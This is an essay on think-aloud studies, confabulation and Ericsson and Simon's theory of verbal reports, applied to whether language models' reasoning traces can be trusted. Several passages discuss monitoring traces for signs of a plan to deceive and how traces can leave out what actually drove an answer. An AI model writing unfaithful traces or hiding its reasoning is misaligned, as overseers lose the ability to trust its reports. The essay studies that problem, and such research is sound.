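# Think-aloud studies, human confabulation and trust in language models' reasoning traces

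## Thinking aloud, explaining oneself and writing out reasoning

In psychology, a verbal report is what a person says about their own thinking. Psychologists have collected verbal reports since the first laboratories of the nineteenth century, and for most of that time they have disagreed about how far to believe them. The same question now applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these models write out a passage of reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give an answer. Developers and safety researchers read these traces to find out how a model arrived at an answer and to catch signs of a plan to deceive. The traces are reliable for this only to the extent that they match the process that actually produced the answer. Researchers have studied this kind of problem longest in people.

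A woman multiplying 17 by 45 in her head is thinking aloud when she mutters "seven forty-fives, three hundred and fifteen... four hundred and fifty... seven hundred and sixty-five". A shopper is explaining herself when someone asks why she chose a pair of stockings and she answers that the knit was finer. A language model given the same multiplication is writing out reasoning when it writes that it will first multiply 45 by 7 to get 315 and then add 450, before giving the answer, 765.

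The woman doing the sum says parts of the work aloud as she does it, without addressing anyone, and a listener could check them against the arithmetic. When someone asks the shopper for a reason, she has already chosen, and she may never have had the reason she gives in mind (in the experiment behind the example, all the pairs were identical). The model's text resembles the woman's muttering in that it comes before the answer and contains intermediate results. But it also runs in complete sentences, with a "first" and a "then", as people talk when they explain a method to someone else. The wording alone cannot settle whether the text is more like thinking aloud or explaining, because that also requires knowing how each kind of utterance is produced.

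### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud report | What a person says when an experimenter asks her to voice her thoughts during a task, without explaining them | "Seven fives, thirty-five, carry three" |
| Concurrent report | A report that a person gives while doing the task | A driver names each hazard as she notices it |
| Retrospective report | A report that a person gives after finishing the task | A chess player recalls, after the game, which moves she considered |
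| Reactivity | A change in the thinking that comes from having to report it | A player who must justify every move begins to pick moves that are easy to justify |
| Veridicality | How accurately a human report matches the thinking it describes, free of omissions and inventions | A solver who made three attempts and mentions two has left something out |
| Confabulation | A sincere but false account of one's own reasons or past, with no intent to deceive | The shopper believes in the finer knit, and it played no part |
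| Faithfulness | How accurately a reasoning trace reflects the computation that produced the answer | A trace full of algebra is unfaithful if the model took its answer from a hint in the question |

Thinking aloud is only one kind of concurrent report. A driver told to report hazards as she notices them is also reporting concurrently, but she has to keep checking what she notices against the instruction, which is extra work. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, the paper that did most to bring verbal reports back into psychology, grouped such filtering with inferring and explaining, not with plain thinking aloud. Jäkel and Schreiber (2013), in *Introspection in Problem Solving*, draw a similar distinction between thinking aloud and introspection. People who think aloud say whatever comes to mind, however incoherent, and the experimenter interferes as little as possible.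 In an introspective study the experimenter asks questions, so the subject must observe her thoughts, reflect on them and put them in an order that someone else can follow. Any of those steps may distort the report or disturb the thinking.

Veridicality and faithfulness are parallel ideas, and using the first for people's reports and the second for models' traces helps to keep the two cases distinct. Confabulation has no parallel term for models. It implies sincerity, which nobody knows how to establish for a language model, so the word is best kept for people. A trace can be called unfaithful without implying anything about what the model believed.

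### How a model produces a reasoning trace

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. If *x* is the user's question and *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are the tokens of the model's reasoning trace, each step draws *z*ₜ from the distribution *p*(*z*ₜ | *x*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₜ₋₁). At some point the model produces a marker that ends the trace, and the same network then generates the answer in the same way.

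A trace can therefore contribute to the answer. Once "315" is in the sequence, every later step has it as an input, much as a person doing long multiplication on paper can look back at an earlier line. On Ericsson and Simon's account, muttering doesn't contribute in this way, because speech only follows the thinking and at most slows it a little. Yet each token is also the result of a great deal of arithmetic across the network's many layers, and only the token that the software draws appears in the text. Later steps can use some of the internal results directly, without going through the words. A model might reach 765 through the written steps or through an internal route that has little to do with them, and the text could be identical in both cases.

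Training does not remove the ambiguity. A model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing, which includes people working through problems and people justifying themselves. Developers then train it to reason, mainly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program marks the answers, and the network is updated to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable. If *y* is the answer and *r*(*y*) its reward, the basic update follows the average of *r*(*y*) ∇ log *p*(*z*, *y* | *x*), where ∇ gives the direction of adjustment that makes the whole attempt more likely. The reward depends only on *y*, but the update affects every token of the trace *z*. Nothing in the formula compares the trace with the computation behind the answer, so a trace with an irrelevant or mistaken step gets the same reward as a sound one if the answer is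 right. Some developers add smaller rewards for keeping to one language or a set format, but these do not measure faithfulness either.

Reasoning traces can be faithful. When a problem is too hard for the network to solve without writing anything down, training reinforces the steps that help, and a step helps only if later computation uses it. Experiments are needed to determine how often these useful steps are also an accurate record of the network's reasoning.

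For some of their models, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic show users a model-written summary instead of the full reasoning trace. Summarising involves selecting and rewording, so the summary can omit an important sentence. If a user later asks the model how it got its answer, the model generates a new text, whose closest human counterpart is a retrospective report.

### Introspection, its critics and the return of verbal reports

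The main objection to introspection predates the laboratories that practised it. In 1830 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that a thinker cannot divide in two, one part reasoning while the other watches. This is the most extreme form of the worry about reactivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how psychologists answered it. William James accepted the point and recommended looking back immediately after the thought had passed. Wilhelm Wundt held that trained observers could attend to simple experiences, such as seeing red, without much disturbing them, and he reportedly discounted anyone with fewer than 50,000 practice trials. Edward Titchener, who wrote a 1,600-page training manual, thought that introspection became almost automatic in a well-trained observer and so distorted very little, a claim that the philosopher Schwitzgebel finds not entirely convincing.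 Training did not bring agreement. Psychologists disagreed about whether a thought can occur without any sensory image, and each side had only its own introspection to offer as evidence. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, describes the result as a "my introspection against yours" standoff.

From the 1910s the behaviourists, who wanted psychology to study only stimuli and observable responses, used such disputes to attack the whole method of introspection. Karl Lashley, in a 1923 attack quoted by Ericsson and Simon, allowed that introspection might make a "preliminary survey", but "the chain and transit of objective measurement" had to follow. Behaviourists still accepted some verbal reports. John Watson, the movement's founder, thought that asking people to think aloud taught more than "the unscientific method of introspection". Watson (1920), in *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language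 Mechanisms?*, describes a guest puzzling over a curved nickel pan on a stand near a shower. The guest thought it was an invalid's table, then a failed invention, then something to weigh a baby in, and gave up each idea in turn. On the third day, knowing by then that the landlady was a hairdresser, he saw that the curve fitted a person's neck and that the pan was for washing hair. Watson compared the false starts, which a retrospective report might easily have left out, to those of a rat in a maze.

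Watson's guest also supports a warning from Costall (2006), in *‘Introspectionism’ and the mythical origins of scientific psychology*. Costall argues that introspectionism never dominated psychology and that introspection never went away. On this view, the textbook history of a science founded on introspection, a behaviourist revolution against it and a cognitive revolution against behaviourism is largely myth at all three stages. But psychologists did change how they used people's words after the 1950s. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon treated human thinking as information processing, built computer programs that solved problems, and used transcripts of people thinking aloud to work out which steps such a program should take. One chapter of their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving* analyses a single transcript of one person solving a problem. Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis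 as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, were already trying to automate this work, which they defined as inferring a person's information processes from what the person says while solving a problem. In this research the investigator developed the theory from the speaker's words, whereas the introspectionists had asked their observers for something much closer to a finished description of the mind.

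The sharpest modern challenge came from social psychology. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, concluded that people may have "little or no direct introspective access to higher order cognitive processes" such as judging and choosing. Someone asked how they came up with their mother's maiden name can usually say only that it just came to them, yet the same person readily gives reasons for liking a friend or taking a job. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people find these reasons by consulting general beliefs about what causes what and naming a plausible cause, rather than by observing their own thinking. The report is then correct only if the plausible cause happens to be the real one. In one study they cite, by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions and shifted towards the position they had defended. When the experimenters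 asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as the old one.

Ericsson and Simon replied in 1980 that verbal reports are "a valuable and thoroughly reliable source of information about cognitive processes", provided the investigator elicits them with care. Their argument rests on a model of what short-term memory holds when a person speaks. In most of the studies in the 1977 review, they pointed out, investigators asked questions too late for that memory to help, or asked about things that had never been in it. In one study, subjects were told that they had accepted more electric shock than average and were asked why they supposed they had. They could not answer from memory, because they had not been comparing themselves with the average during the experiment.

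The two conclusions are less opposed than they sound. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know the focus of their attention and the intermediate results of their mental operations, and Ericsson and Simon thought people could report much the same things. Ericsson and Simon conceded that the 1977 studies contained little data on what subjects had attended to, and that without further experiments one could "only speculate". Their explanation of the failures fits the studies, but they proposed it afterwards. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, thought that both sides had claimed too much. In his view, Nisbett and Wilson had generalised from a few kinds of experiment to cognitive processes in general. Against Ericsson and Simon, he noted that some of his own subjects needed half an hour to describe one second of experience, and often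 reported several things going on at once, more than a single stream of speech could convey.

Thinking aloud later fell out of favour in cognitive science because transcribing and coding the recordings took so much labour. Language models have now greatly reduced that labour. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people thinking aloud over arithmetic puzzles and used a language model to turn the transcripts into diagrams of each person's search for a solution. They call what they collected "human reasoning traces", much the same name as is used for the reasoning that language models write out.

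### What an argument from precedent needs

An argument from people to language models needs a result about people, the condition that produced it, and evidence that the condition holds for the model. A shared name or a general likeness is not enough. Without that evidence, we can't conclude that a model's chain of thought is reliable because thinking aloud is reliable in people, or that models make up their reasons because people do. Ericsson and Simon made a related point about instruments, remarking that anyone who weighs objects needs at least a rudimentary theory of the pan balance. A pan balance works on a bench because gravity pulls on both pans, so even an undamaged one is useless in orbit.

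Think-aloud studies are a favourable precedent for trusting models' reasoning traces. In a range of experiments, concurrent reports, which people give while doing a task, have agreed well with other measures of what they were doing. According to Ericsson and Simon, the speaker must be voicing attended information, meaning what she holds in short-term memory at that moment. If she is multiplying 17 by 45, this would include the carried 3 and the intermediate product 315, but not how she knows that three and four make seven, which comes straight from long-term memory and leaves no steps to report. To apply the result to a model, one would need evidence that the network has something that functions like short-term memory and that the trace draws on it. It is easy to establish that the trace comes before the answer, but that addresses only the timing.

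Applying findings about human confabulation to language models needs just as much support as applying those from think-aloud studies. People name false causes when they are asked about something they never attended to and answer with a plausible theory. Human writing contains many plausible theories of why people do things, so a model trained on it can surely produce one. Finding out whether it has done so in a particular trace takes an experiment, such as planting a hint that demonstrably changes the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it.

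When a condition fails, the precedent no longer applies, but the trace might still be faithful for reasons with no human parallel. For example, a calculation may be too long for the network to complete without writing the steps down. The conditions can also hold for one sentence of a trace and fail for the next. "7 × 45 = 315" is an intermediate result, like those the woman muttered. If the model adds that it split 17 into 10 and 7 because this makes errors less likely, it is giving a reason for a choice, which is closer to what the shopper did.

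## The theory of when spoken thoughts can be trusted

To distinguish an intermediate result from a reason supplied for a listener, we need an account of how people come to say each. Ericsson and Simon proposed one in 1980. They treated what a person says as data, like reaction times or eye movements, that a theory of thinking has to reproduce. They did not assume that speakers describe their own minds correctly. When a woman doing a sum mutters "carry the three", the investigator knows for certain only that she said it, and must work out what process would have produced those words at that moment.

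Ericsson (1987), in *Theoretical Implications from Protocol Analysis on Testing and Measurement*, explains how protocol analysis differs from the older introspection. Introspectionists accepted X as true if a respected observer reported it. Ericsson infers only that the speaker attended to X. If a subject says "I always do X", Ericsson infers that the subject believes it at that moment, rightly or wrongly.

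### What a speaker has to draw on

The theory describes thinking as a sequence of states, with mental operations turning each state into the next. The person uses several memories in the process. Sensory stores briefly keep what the eyes and ears take in. Long-term memory is vast and fairly permanent, but storing one new item there takes roughly eight to ten seconds. Short-term memory is quick to use, but Ericsson and Simon put its capacity at only "a small number (four?)" of chunks. A chunk is any familiar pattern, such as a word or a known number, and short-term memory holds only a pointer to it, much as a catalogue card gives the location of a book. A control mechanism called the central processor selects the few items that enter short-term memory, which are the attended information. As new items arrive, older ones may drop out.

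Information can enter short-term memory by recognition or by association. Recognition may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds, and its intermediate stages leave nothing in short-term memory, so a man who recognises a friend across the street cannot say which features he used. Association takes several hundred milliseconds a step, and the steps may pass through short-term memory. Someone trying to remember a name can spend tens of seconds going from one cue to another and can report many of the cues.

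Someone thinking aloud says part of what is in her short-term memory. If she reports afterwards, she can use whatever is still there, but she has to search long-term memory for the rest, and may find nothing or a similar memory instead. In either case, she can only guess at information that never entered her short-term memory, though she may guess right.

Few of these assumptions were controversial, and Ericsson and Simon chose them partly for that reason. For example, their argument doesn't depend on whether short-term memory is a separate store or just the currently active part of long-term memory.

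### Multiplying 17 by 45

Ericsson and Simon list what short-term memory might hold at various points while someone multiplies 17 by 45: 45, 17, 7, the instruction to multiply, a carried 3, the intermediate product 315, then 45 again, 1, the instructions to multiply and to add, and finally 765. The person first multiplies 45 by 7. Seven times 5 is 35, so she keeps the 5 and carries the 3. Seven times 4 is 28, and adding the carried 3 makes 31, which gives 315. The 1 in 17 stands for ten, so she then adds 450 and gets 765.

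The list does not include how she knows that seven fives are thirty-five, because she retrieves that fact directly from long-term memory, with no steps to report. Ericsson and Simon expected short-term memory to register processes lasting a second or two, but not faster ones such as the activity of nerve cells. They did not insist on these particular entries, because the entries depend on the person's strategy. Someone who doubled 45 to 90, multiplied by 17 and halved the resulting 1,530 would never have 315 in mind.

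Ericsson prints a real transcript of a similar calculation, 36 × 24. The speaker says "4 times 6 is 24", then "4", "carry the 2", "4 times 3 is 12", "14" and "144", works through the second row to 720 in the same way, and arrives at 864. The speaker doesn't mention adding the carried 2 to 12 to get 14. Near the end the speaker says "144 plus 72", although the answer shows that the number added was 720. Anyone who knows long multiplication can work out what happened in both places, but the words alone are not enough. Ericsson's main point is that the intermediate steps do not differ in principle from the final answer, so an experimenter who accepts "864" as evidence that the speaker reached 864 has the same grounds for accepting "144".

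### Three levels of putting thoughts into words

Ericsson and Simon sorted verbal reports into three levels according to what happens between attending to something and speaking. At Level 1, the thought is already in words, like the digits in a sum. Saying it makes no further demand on short-term memory, so they predicted that speaking would neither change the thinking nor slow it down.

At Level 2 the thought has some other form, such as a mental picture, and the person has to put it into words. In one of Ericsson's examples, a woman counts the windows in her parents' house aloud from memory, room by room. If she was picturing the rooms, she was recoding them into words as she went. Recoding takes time and a little mental capacity, so the theory predicts that people will work more slowly and leave some gaps in their reports, but that the steps of their thinking will stay largely the same.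 Most think-aloud experiments allow for Level 2, because experimenters usually tell subjects to take their time.

Level 3 covers reports that require extra thinking. The person may have to check each thought against a category the experimenter has named, infer something she had not noticed, or give reasons. A player who must justify every move has to consider relations between moves that she might otherwise have ignored. Ericsson and Simon expected such reports to change the thinking itself, unless the person would have worked out the same information anyway.

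They also distinguish three ways a task and speech can be related. The two can be separate, as when an experimenter has someone count backwards in threes while looking at pictures, to see how much one activity interferes with the other. In a think-aloud study, speech depends on the task, because the speaker voices the information that solving the problem brings to attention. When the speaker is asked for reasons, the task depends on the speech instead. She has to meet requirements of form and content, and she changes how she works on the task to meet them. A language model's reasoning trace doesn't fit any of these arrangements exactly. The text depends on the task, as in thinking aloud, but it also affects the model's work on the task, even when nobody has asked for an explanation.

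### Practised skills and recognition

With practice, people can lose the ability to report steps they could once report. Ericsson and Simon compare this to the difference between interpreting and compiling a computer program. An interpreter runs the program one instruction at a time, so a programmer can inspect the intermediate values along the way. A compiler first translates the program into a form that typically runs about ten times as fast but is less flexible and leaves fewer intermediate values to inspect. Similarly, a practised person works much faster, and her intermediate results no longer pass through short-term memory.

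Two of the experiments they cite fit the comparison. In 1966 Dean and Martin had people learn pairs of items, and many linked the two items through a third they had learned earlier. A group that practised for ten extra trials reported fewer of these links. In 1935 Rees and Israel gave people a long series of anagrams, all scrambled in the same simple order. People came to rely on the order without reporting that they had noticed it, but they did notice when the order was more complicated.

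Some retrieval is like this even without laboratory practice. Many people asked to name a word beginning with "a" say "apple", and can report only that it came to mind. If the experimenter then asks why they chose it, they may suggest that they learned it with the alphabet. Ericsson agrees with Nisbett and Wilson that such a guess is no better than a guess about why somebody else said "apple".

Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, point out that experts do voice a good deal of planning, evaluation and reasoning when they think aloud, and that their superior performance depends on it. A chess master who can't say how she noticed a promising move may still be able to report the replies she considered before playing it.

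### What a report leaves out

Ericsson and Simon give three reasons why information may be missing from a report. The person may never have attended to it. She may have had it in short-term memory but not said it. People tend to fall silent when a task becomes demanding, and a thought that leads straight to the next action can be gone before they have time to voice it. Or she may have attended to it earlier and be unable to retrieve it now. Repeatedly subtracting seven from a number for a few seconds is enough to destroy what someone was holding in short-term memory.

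Even a good think-aloud report contains a lot of silence. Deffner and Ericsson timed speakers and found that they talked in bursts of 100 to 150 words a minute, separated by pauses that took up most of the session. The psychologist Karl Duncker, who collected many protocols (transcripts of people thinking aloud), warned in a book published in English in 1945 that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". People can have thoughts they don't voice, so a thought's absence from a protocol is weak evidence that the person didn't have it. Ericsson and Simon adopt Duncker's rule and add that gaps do not invalidate the rest of a report.

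The rule holds only "relatively", as Duncker put it, and only under decent conditions. Ericsson and Simon allow that false information can get into a report when a vague question calls up a related memory instead of the right one, or when people fill gaps by inference. In a study by Rommetveit and Kvale, a boy playing on a wheel of fortune had learned to anticipate from a pattern whether he would win. When the experimenters asked how the winning and losing patterns differed, he said he did not know. When they pressed him, he gave a description that did not fit the patterns, so it was a worse report than his first answer.

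If Duncker's rule applied to reasoning traces, a trace that states a plan to deceive would be good evidence that the model has one, while a trace that doesn't mention a plan would be only weak evidence that it has none. But the rule can trust what people say only because their words come from information they are attending to. Without a similar reason to trust what models write, only the rule's warning about omissions applies to traces.

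### A "yes" and an unprompted mention

Ericsson and Simon compare three ways an investigator might find out whether someone solving a puzzle used X as a subgoal, an intermediate aim on the way to the solution. The investigator can ask "Did you use X as a subgoal?" and get a "yes". The investigator can ask more openly whether the person used any subgoals and, if so, which. Or the investigator can ask nothing about subgoals and hear the person say that she was first trying to get X.

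All three replies support the same conclusion, but they differ in how easily the person could have given them without having used X. Someone can say "yes" because X sounds sensible or because the experimenter seems to expect it. The more open question still reveals the experimenter's interest in subgoals, so the person may look for a plausible one. It is harder to explain why someone would mention X unprompted, at the right point in the work, unless she had it in mind. The evidence is stronger still if X is relevant to the problem and her moves fit it.

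A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. The strength of evidence *E* for the claim *U*, that the person used X, is the likelihood ratio *P*(*E* | *U*) / *P*(*E* | not *U*). Suppose that 90% of people who used X would say "yes" to the direct question, and so would 60% of those who did not. The ratio is 1.5, so a "yes" raises the probability that the person used X from 50% to only 60%. Suppose also that 30% of those who used X would mention it unprompted, against 2% of the others. An unprompted mention then has a ratio of 15 and raises the probability from 50% to about 94%. The same numbers illustrate Duncker's rule for omissions. If the person never mentions X, the ratio is 70% to 98%, or about 0.71, and the probability falls only from 50% to about 42%.

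Ericsson and Simon note that psychologists already follow this reasoning elsewhere. Experimenters ask subjects to state the solution to a problem, not just to raise a hand when they have solved it, because it is hard to see how someone could state the solution without having found it. A direct question can also do harm later in the session, since it tells the subject what to look out for on the next problem.

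### Inner speech and speech for others

The 1998 paper is a reply to Smagorinsky, who had argued that putting thinking into words takes it to a new level of articulation, and so changes it. Ericsson and Simon agree that this happens when people describe or explain their thinking to someone else, but deny that it happens when people merely voice their thoughts. They match these two cases to the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky's distinction between speech intended for others and inner speech, which "appears disconnected and incomplete".

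Ericsson and Simon's sample of inner speech, from someone multiplying 24 by 36, includes "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". People talking like this rarely finish a sentence or correct a slip of the tongue. A speaker who wants someone else to follow has to unpack compressed thoughts, make clear what each word refers to, and notice and repair anything that might confuse. Ericsson and Simon argue that this affects the thinking as well as the wording, because people who must explain themselves lean towards orderly methods that are easy to describe. They class this explanatory speech as Level 3. Students who explain material to themselves often understand it better, but what they say is then a poor record of how they would have thought without explaining.

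Listeners also affect what people are willing to say. A chess player who thought aloud during a match would give away her plans, and a doctor who voiced every possible diagnosis would frighten the patient. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot avoided this problem by asking strong players to think aloud while choosing a move in positions from unfamiliar games, with no opponent in the room.

Even without an opponent, people keep the habit of explaining, which Ericsson and Simon describe as deeply ingrained, especially in students. They recommend warm-up exercises such as mental multiplication. Ericsson quotes Krutetskii's instruction from his research on mathematical problem solving: "Pretend there is no one here but yourself." Current practice is similar. In *Assessing Metacognitive Regulation during Problem Solving*, the experimenters had participants practise on multiplication problems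 and told them not to do any extra thinking or filter what they said. They also told participants that they were recording their words to understand their thinking. People in a think-aloud study therefore know that someone will listen, and the instructions can at most stop them from composing their remarks for that listener.

### Five conditions and two checks

The five validity conditions in the table are reconstructed from Ericsson and Simon's 1980 and 1998 papers, neither of which gives a numbered list.

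| Condition | Reason in the theory | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The report is concurrent | A person soon loses what is in short-term memory | After a long session, a subject describes her general method |
| It covers attended information | Nobody can remember what never entered short-term memory | A man names the features by which he recognised a face |
| It needs little recoding | Finding words takes time and capacity from the task | A woman describes a complicated drawing while trying to memorise it |
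| It is not an explanation | Giving reasons can require information that the task did not | A subject says why "apple" came to mind |
| It is not addressed to an audience | A speaker who wants others to follow reorganises her thoughts | A student takes a class through a problem at the blackboard |

The conditions are not equally strict. Recoding is a matter of degree, and a retrospective report can be almost as good as a concurrent one if it comes straight after a short task. Ericsson expects such a report to be fairly complete for tasks of about 5 to 30 seconds. The last two conditions often fail together, because people usually explain things to somebody, but either can fail without the other. A student working alone can explain each step to herself, and a speaker who gives no reasons can still keep an embarrassing thought from the experimenter.

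One way to check a report is to have a comparable group do the same task in silence and see whether the speakers get as many answers right and reach them by the same steps. If they don't, talking has changed the thinking. Most of the comparisons Ericsson and Simon reviewed in 1980 showed no such change for plain thinking aloud, apart from some slowing. But in *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) found such changes in a task where the theory predicted none, and concluded that experimenters always need a silent group.

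Unchanged performance shows only that talking did no harm, since a person could solve every problem as well as before and still give a poor account of how. So the second check is whether the report agrees with other evidence, such as eye movements, errors, the time taken or the person's later choices. In card-sorting experiments, for example, people nearly always put the card where their stated rule required. This check is harder. Russo and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to test a think-aloud report's accuracy without a second record of the process made at the same time.

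Response times are sometimes enough to check people's reports of their thoughts. Ericsson describes a 1978 study by Hamilton and Sanford, in which people saw two letters, such as M and O, and judged whether they were in alphabetical order. The judgments took longer when the letters were close together in the alphabet, which on its own would suggest a single process of looking up the order that is slower for neighbouring letters. But people's reports, given just after each judgment, were of two kinds: on some trials they had simply known the answer, and on others they had run through a stretch of the alphabet, such as "LMNO". Hamilton and Sanford separated the trials by kind of report. On the recital trials, the times rose in a straight line with the number of letters recited, at about the speed at which people say the alphabet. On the other trials, the distance between the letters made no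 difference. That pattern would be hard to explain if people had been making the recitals up.

### Is the theory circular?

According to the theory, people can report what they attended to. If their reports are an investigator's only evidence of what they attended to, no result could count against the theory. The investigator would conclude that people had attended to whatever they reported accurately and had not attended to whatever they reported falsely.

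Ericsson and Simon come close to this in places. In experiments by Brehmer, people predicted a number from the length of a line, and after each prediction they had to state a rule that another person could apply. This is a Level 3 report, which might have been expected to change their thinking, but it had no measurable effect. Ericsson and Simon answer that the subjects had most likely been working out the number consciously already, so stating the rule added nothing. They may well be right, but if performance had changed, they could have said that the rule was extra information, which would also have fitted the theory.

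Ericsson and Simon admit that they are engaged in "something of a bootstrap operation", since they need a theory of reporting to interpret the data with which they test theories of thinking. They say every science has this problem with its instruments, and argue that investigators avoid a vicious circle by developing and testing the theory of the instrument together with the theory of the task. Psychologists who take a subject's "yes" or "no" at face value also rely on a theory of reporting, but they don't state it. Ericsson and Simon's own safeguard is to keep their theory simple and leave out anything psychologists still dispute.

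Testing the two together does produce predictions that can fail. Anyone who multiplies 17 by 45 in the usual way must hold 315 in mind while working out the next product, so an analysis of the task shows that a person using this method attends to 315, whether or not she says so. The theory of reporting then implies that speakers will often mention 315, will mention it less after long practice, and may forget it if someone asks an hour later. Russo and colleagues found that one of the theory's predictions was wrong, which is also evidence that the theory can be tested.

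The best answer to the charge of circularity is to control attention without relying on people's reports. Kellogg (1982), in *When can we introspect accurately about mental processes?*, did this with pictures of faces that all belonged to one category. Some people only looked at the faces, while others saw them during difficult mental multiplication. The faces did not disturb the arithmetic, which suggested, independently of anything people said, that those doing it were not attending to the faces. Afterwards everyone rated how much attention they had paid to the faces and took a surprise test on the category. Among those who had only looked, people who reported more attention had learned more, with correlations of .55 and .42 in two experiments. Among those doing arithmetic, the ratings had no relation to learning. Forgetting cannot explain the difference, because both groups waited equally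 long before giving their ratings. The evidence is still indirect, since a rating of one's own attention is much cruder than a think-aloud report. The people doing arithmetic also learned less, so there may have been less learning for their ratings to reflect.

*Limits on Introspection* reports a similar result for timing. After each trial, people estimated how long they had taken. Their estimates closely tracked the measured times when they did one task at a time. When a second task overlapped with the first and delayed their response, they left the delay out of their estimates. The experimenters could detect this omission because they had timed the responses.

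The same objection applies to using the five conditions on a language model. If "attended information" means whatever appears in the reasoning trace, every trace meets the second condition, which makes it worthless. To use it, a researcher would have to state in advance which information inside the network counts as attended, and find that information without reading the trace.

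## Comparing spoken or written reasoning with silence

Psychologists can test for reactivity without knowing what anyone was attending to, usually with a silent-control experiment that compares accuracy and time with and without the report. Russo and colleagues regard extra time as a minor problem, because few theories predict the exact timing of tasks that last more than a few seconds. A change in accuracy is more serious, because it suggests that reporting altered the thinking being reported.

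Researchers make a similar comparison with language models by having a model answer the same questions with and without a reasoning trace. The results look very different from those for people, partly because a model loses more by answering without a trace than a person does by staying silent.

### Thinking aloud and accuracy in people

*Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) is the largest human comparison, combining 94 studies that had silent control groups and nearly 3,500 participants in total. People who simply thought aloud scored about 0.06 of a standard deviation below the silent groups (*r* = –.03), a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This result held when the researchers allowed for whether a task was mainly visual. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent groups. Every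 kind of reporting tended to make people slower.

Ericsson and Simon predicted this in 1980, when only a handful of experiments had tested plain thinking aloud. But an average effect near zero can mean that thinking aloud has no effect on any task, or that it helps on some and harms on others. Russo and colleagues found the second pattern in a single experiment. Each of their 24 students did four tasks, one in silence, one while thinking aloud and two with a report after each problem. The table compares silence with thinking aloud.

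| Task | What the theory led them to expect | Change in accuracy | Time in silence | Time aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two gambles | Slower at most | +.20 | 33.8 s | 41.2 s |
| Solving five-letter anagrams | Slower at most | No reliable change | 14.2 s | 20.4 s |
| Adding three three-digit numbers mentally | Possible disruption, because the task fills short-term memory | –.14 | 14.8 s | 15.9 s |
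| Completing visual patterns (Raven's matrices) | Possible disruption, because pictures need recoding into words | No reliable change | 35.8 s | 38.4 s |

Thinking aloud had no reliable effect on accuracy averaged over the four tasks, because the gain on gambles offset the loss on addition. The average alone would therefore have suggested that speaking was harmless. The theory was also a poor guide to which tasks speaking would affect. It gave reason to expect problems with the visual patterns, where nothing changed, but not with the gambles, where accuracy rose by 20 percentage points.

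Russo and colleagues could only speculate about the causes. In one gamble problem, people chose between a .32 chance of $6.90 and a .54 chance of $4.30. The expected payoffs are about $2.21 and $2.32, so a rough guess may well be wrong. People who know that an experimenter will hear their mistakes may do the tedious multiplication instead of taking a shortcut. Hearing their own partial results may also help them remember the numbers. In the addition task, speaking may have competed with holding the column totals in mind. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each accuracy figure comes from only six people, with 45 problems each.

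They therefore called for an empirical check in every study. They hoped that enough checks would eventually produce a list of tasks on which thinking aloud does no harm, so that later experimenters could do without a silent group.

Averaging over people can also hide differences between them. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, describe a study in which thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on Raven's matrices by an average of 11 IQ points but had no effect on younger adults' scores. Thinking aloud made no difference on three other tasks, including mental multiplication. The experimenters found no evidence for their suspicion that thinking aloud helped older people ignore irrelevant information.

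Newer experiments have had mixed results. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, gave 99 people trick questions, such as what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second. (The answer is second, though many people initially think it is first.) They detected no effect of thinking aloud on the number of right answers or on how often people fell for the trick. But Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, had 60 students interpret line graphs relating three variables, such as maize yield, plant density and nitrogen. Students who worked in silence and then gave their interpretation were right more often than those who thought aloud, even though the students thinking aloud were asked only to voice their thoughts and the graphs stayed in view throughout.

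Ali and Peebles tried to rule out other causes. One group thought aloud alone in the room, to test whether the experimenter's presence had affected the results. Another thought aloud and then gave a summary, as the silent group had done. Both scored much closer to the ordinary think-aloud group than to the silent one. Unlike in most silent-control studies, however, the think-aloud participants' speech was both the report of their thinking and their answer. The silent group could settle on an interpretation before saying anything that was scored.

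Thinking aloud seems to change accuracy little or not at all on most tasks, but investigators can't be sure in advance which tasks are the exceptions.

### Faces and insight problems

Some psychologists have argued that certain kinds of thinking get worse when people put them into words. In a 1990 experiment, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found that people who described a face they had seen were later worse at recognising it. They called the effect verbal overshadowing, and proposed that describing a face directs attention to features that are easy to name and away from information that is hard to put into words.

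The effect is real, though its size depends on the procedure. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that a registered replication, with methods fixed in advance, found only a fraction of the original effect when people described the face immediately after seeing it on video. With the original timing, the effect was nearly as large as in 1990.

Ericsson (2002), in *Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non‐verbal experience without reactivity*, replied that this was not a test of thinking aloud, because the experimenters had told people "to describe each facial feature in as much detail as possible" and to keep going for five minutes. Someone free to say whatever came to mind might have said little about the shape of the nose. Ericsson attributed the harm to having to produce a prescribed kind of description. The reply is convincing for faces, since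 the instructions asked for information that people would not otherwise have worked out.

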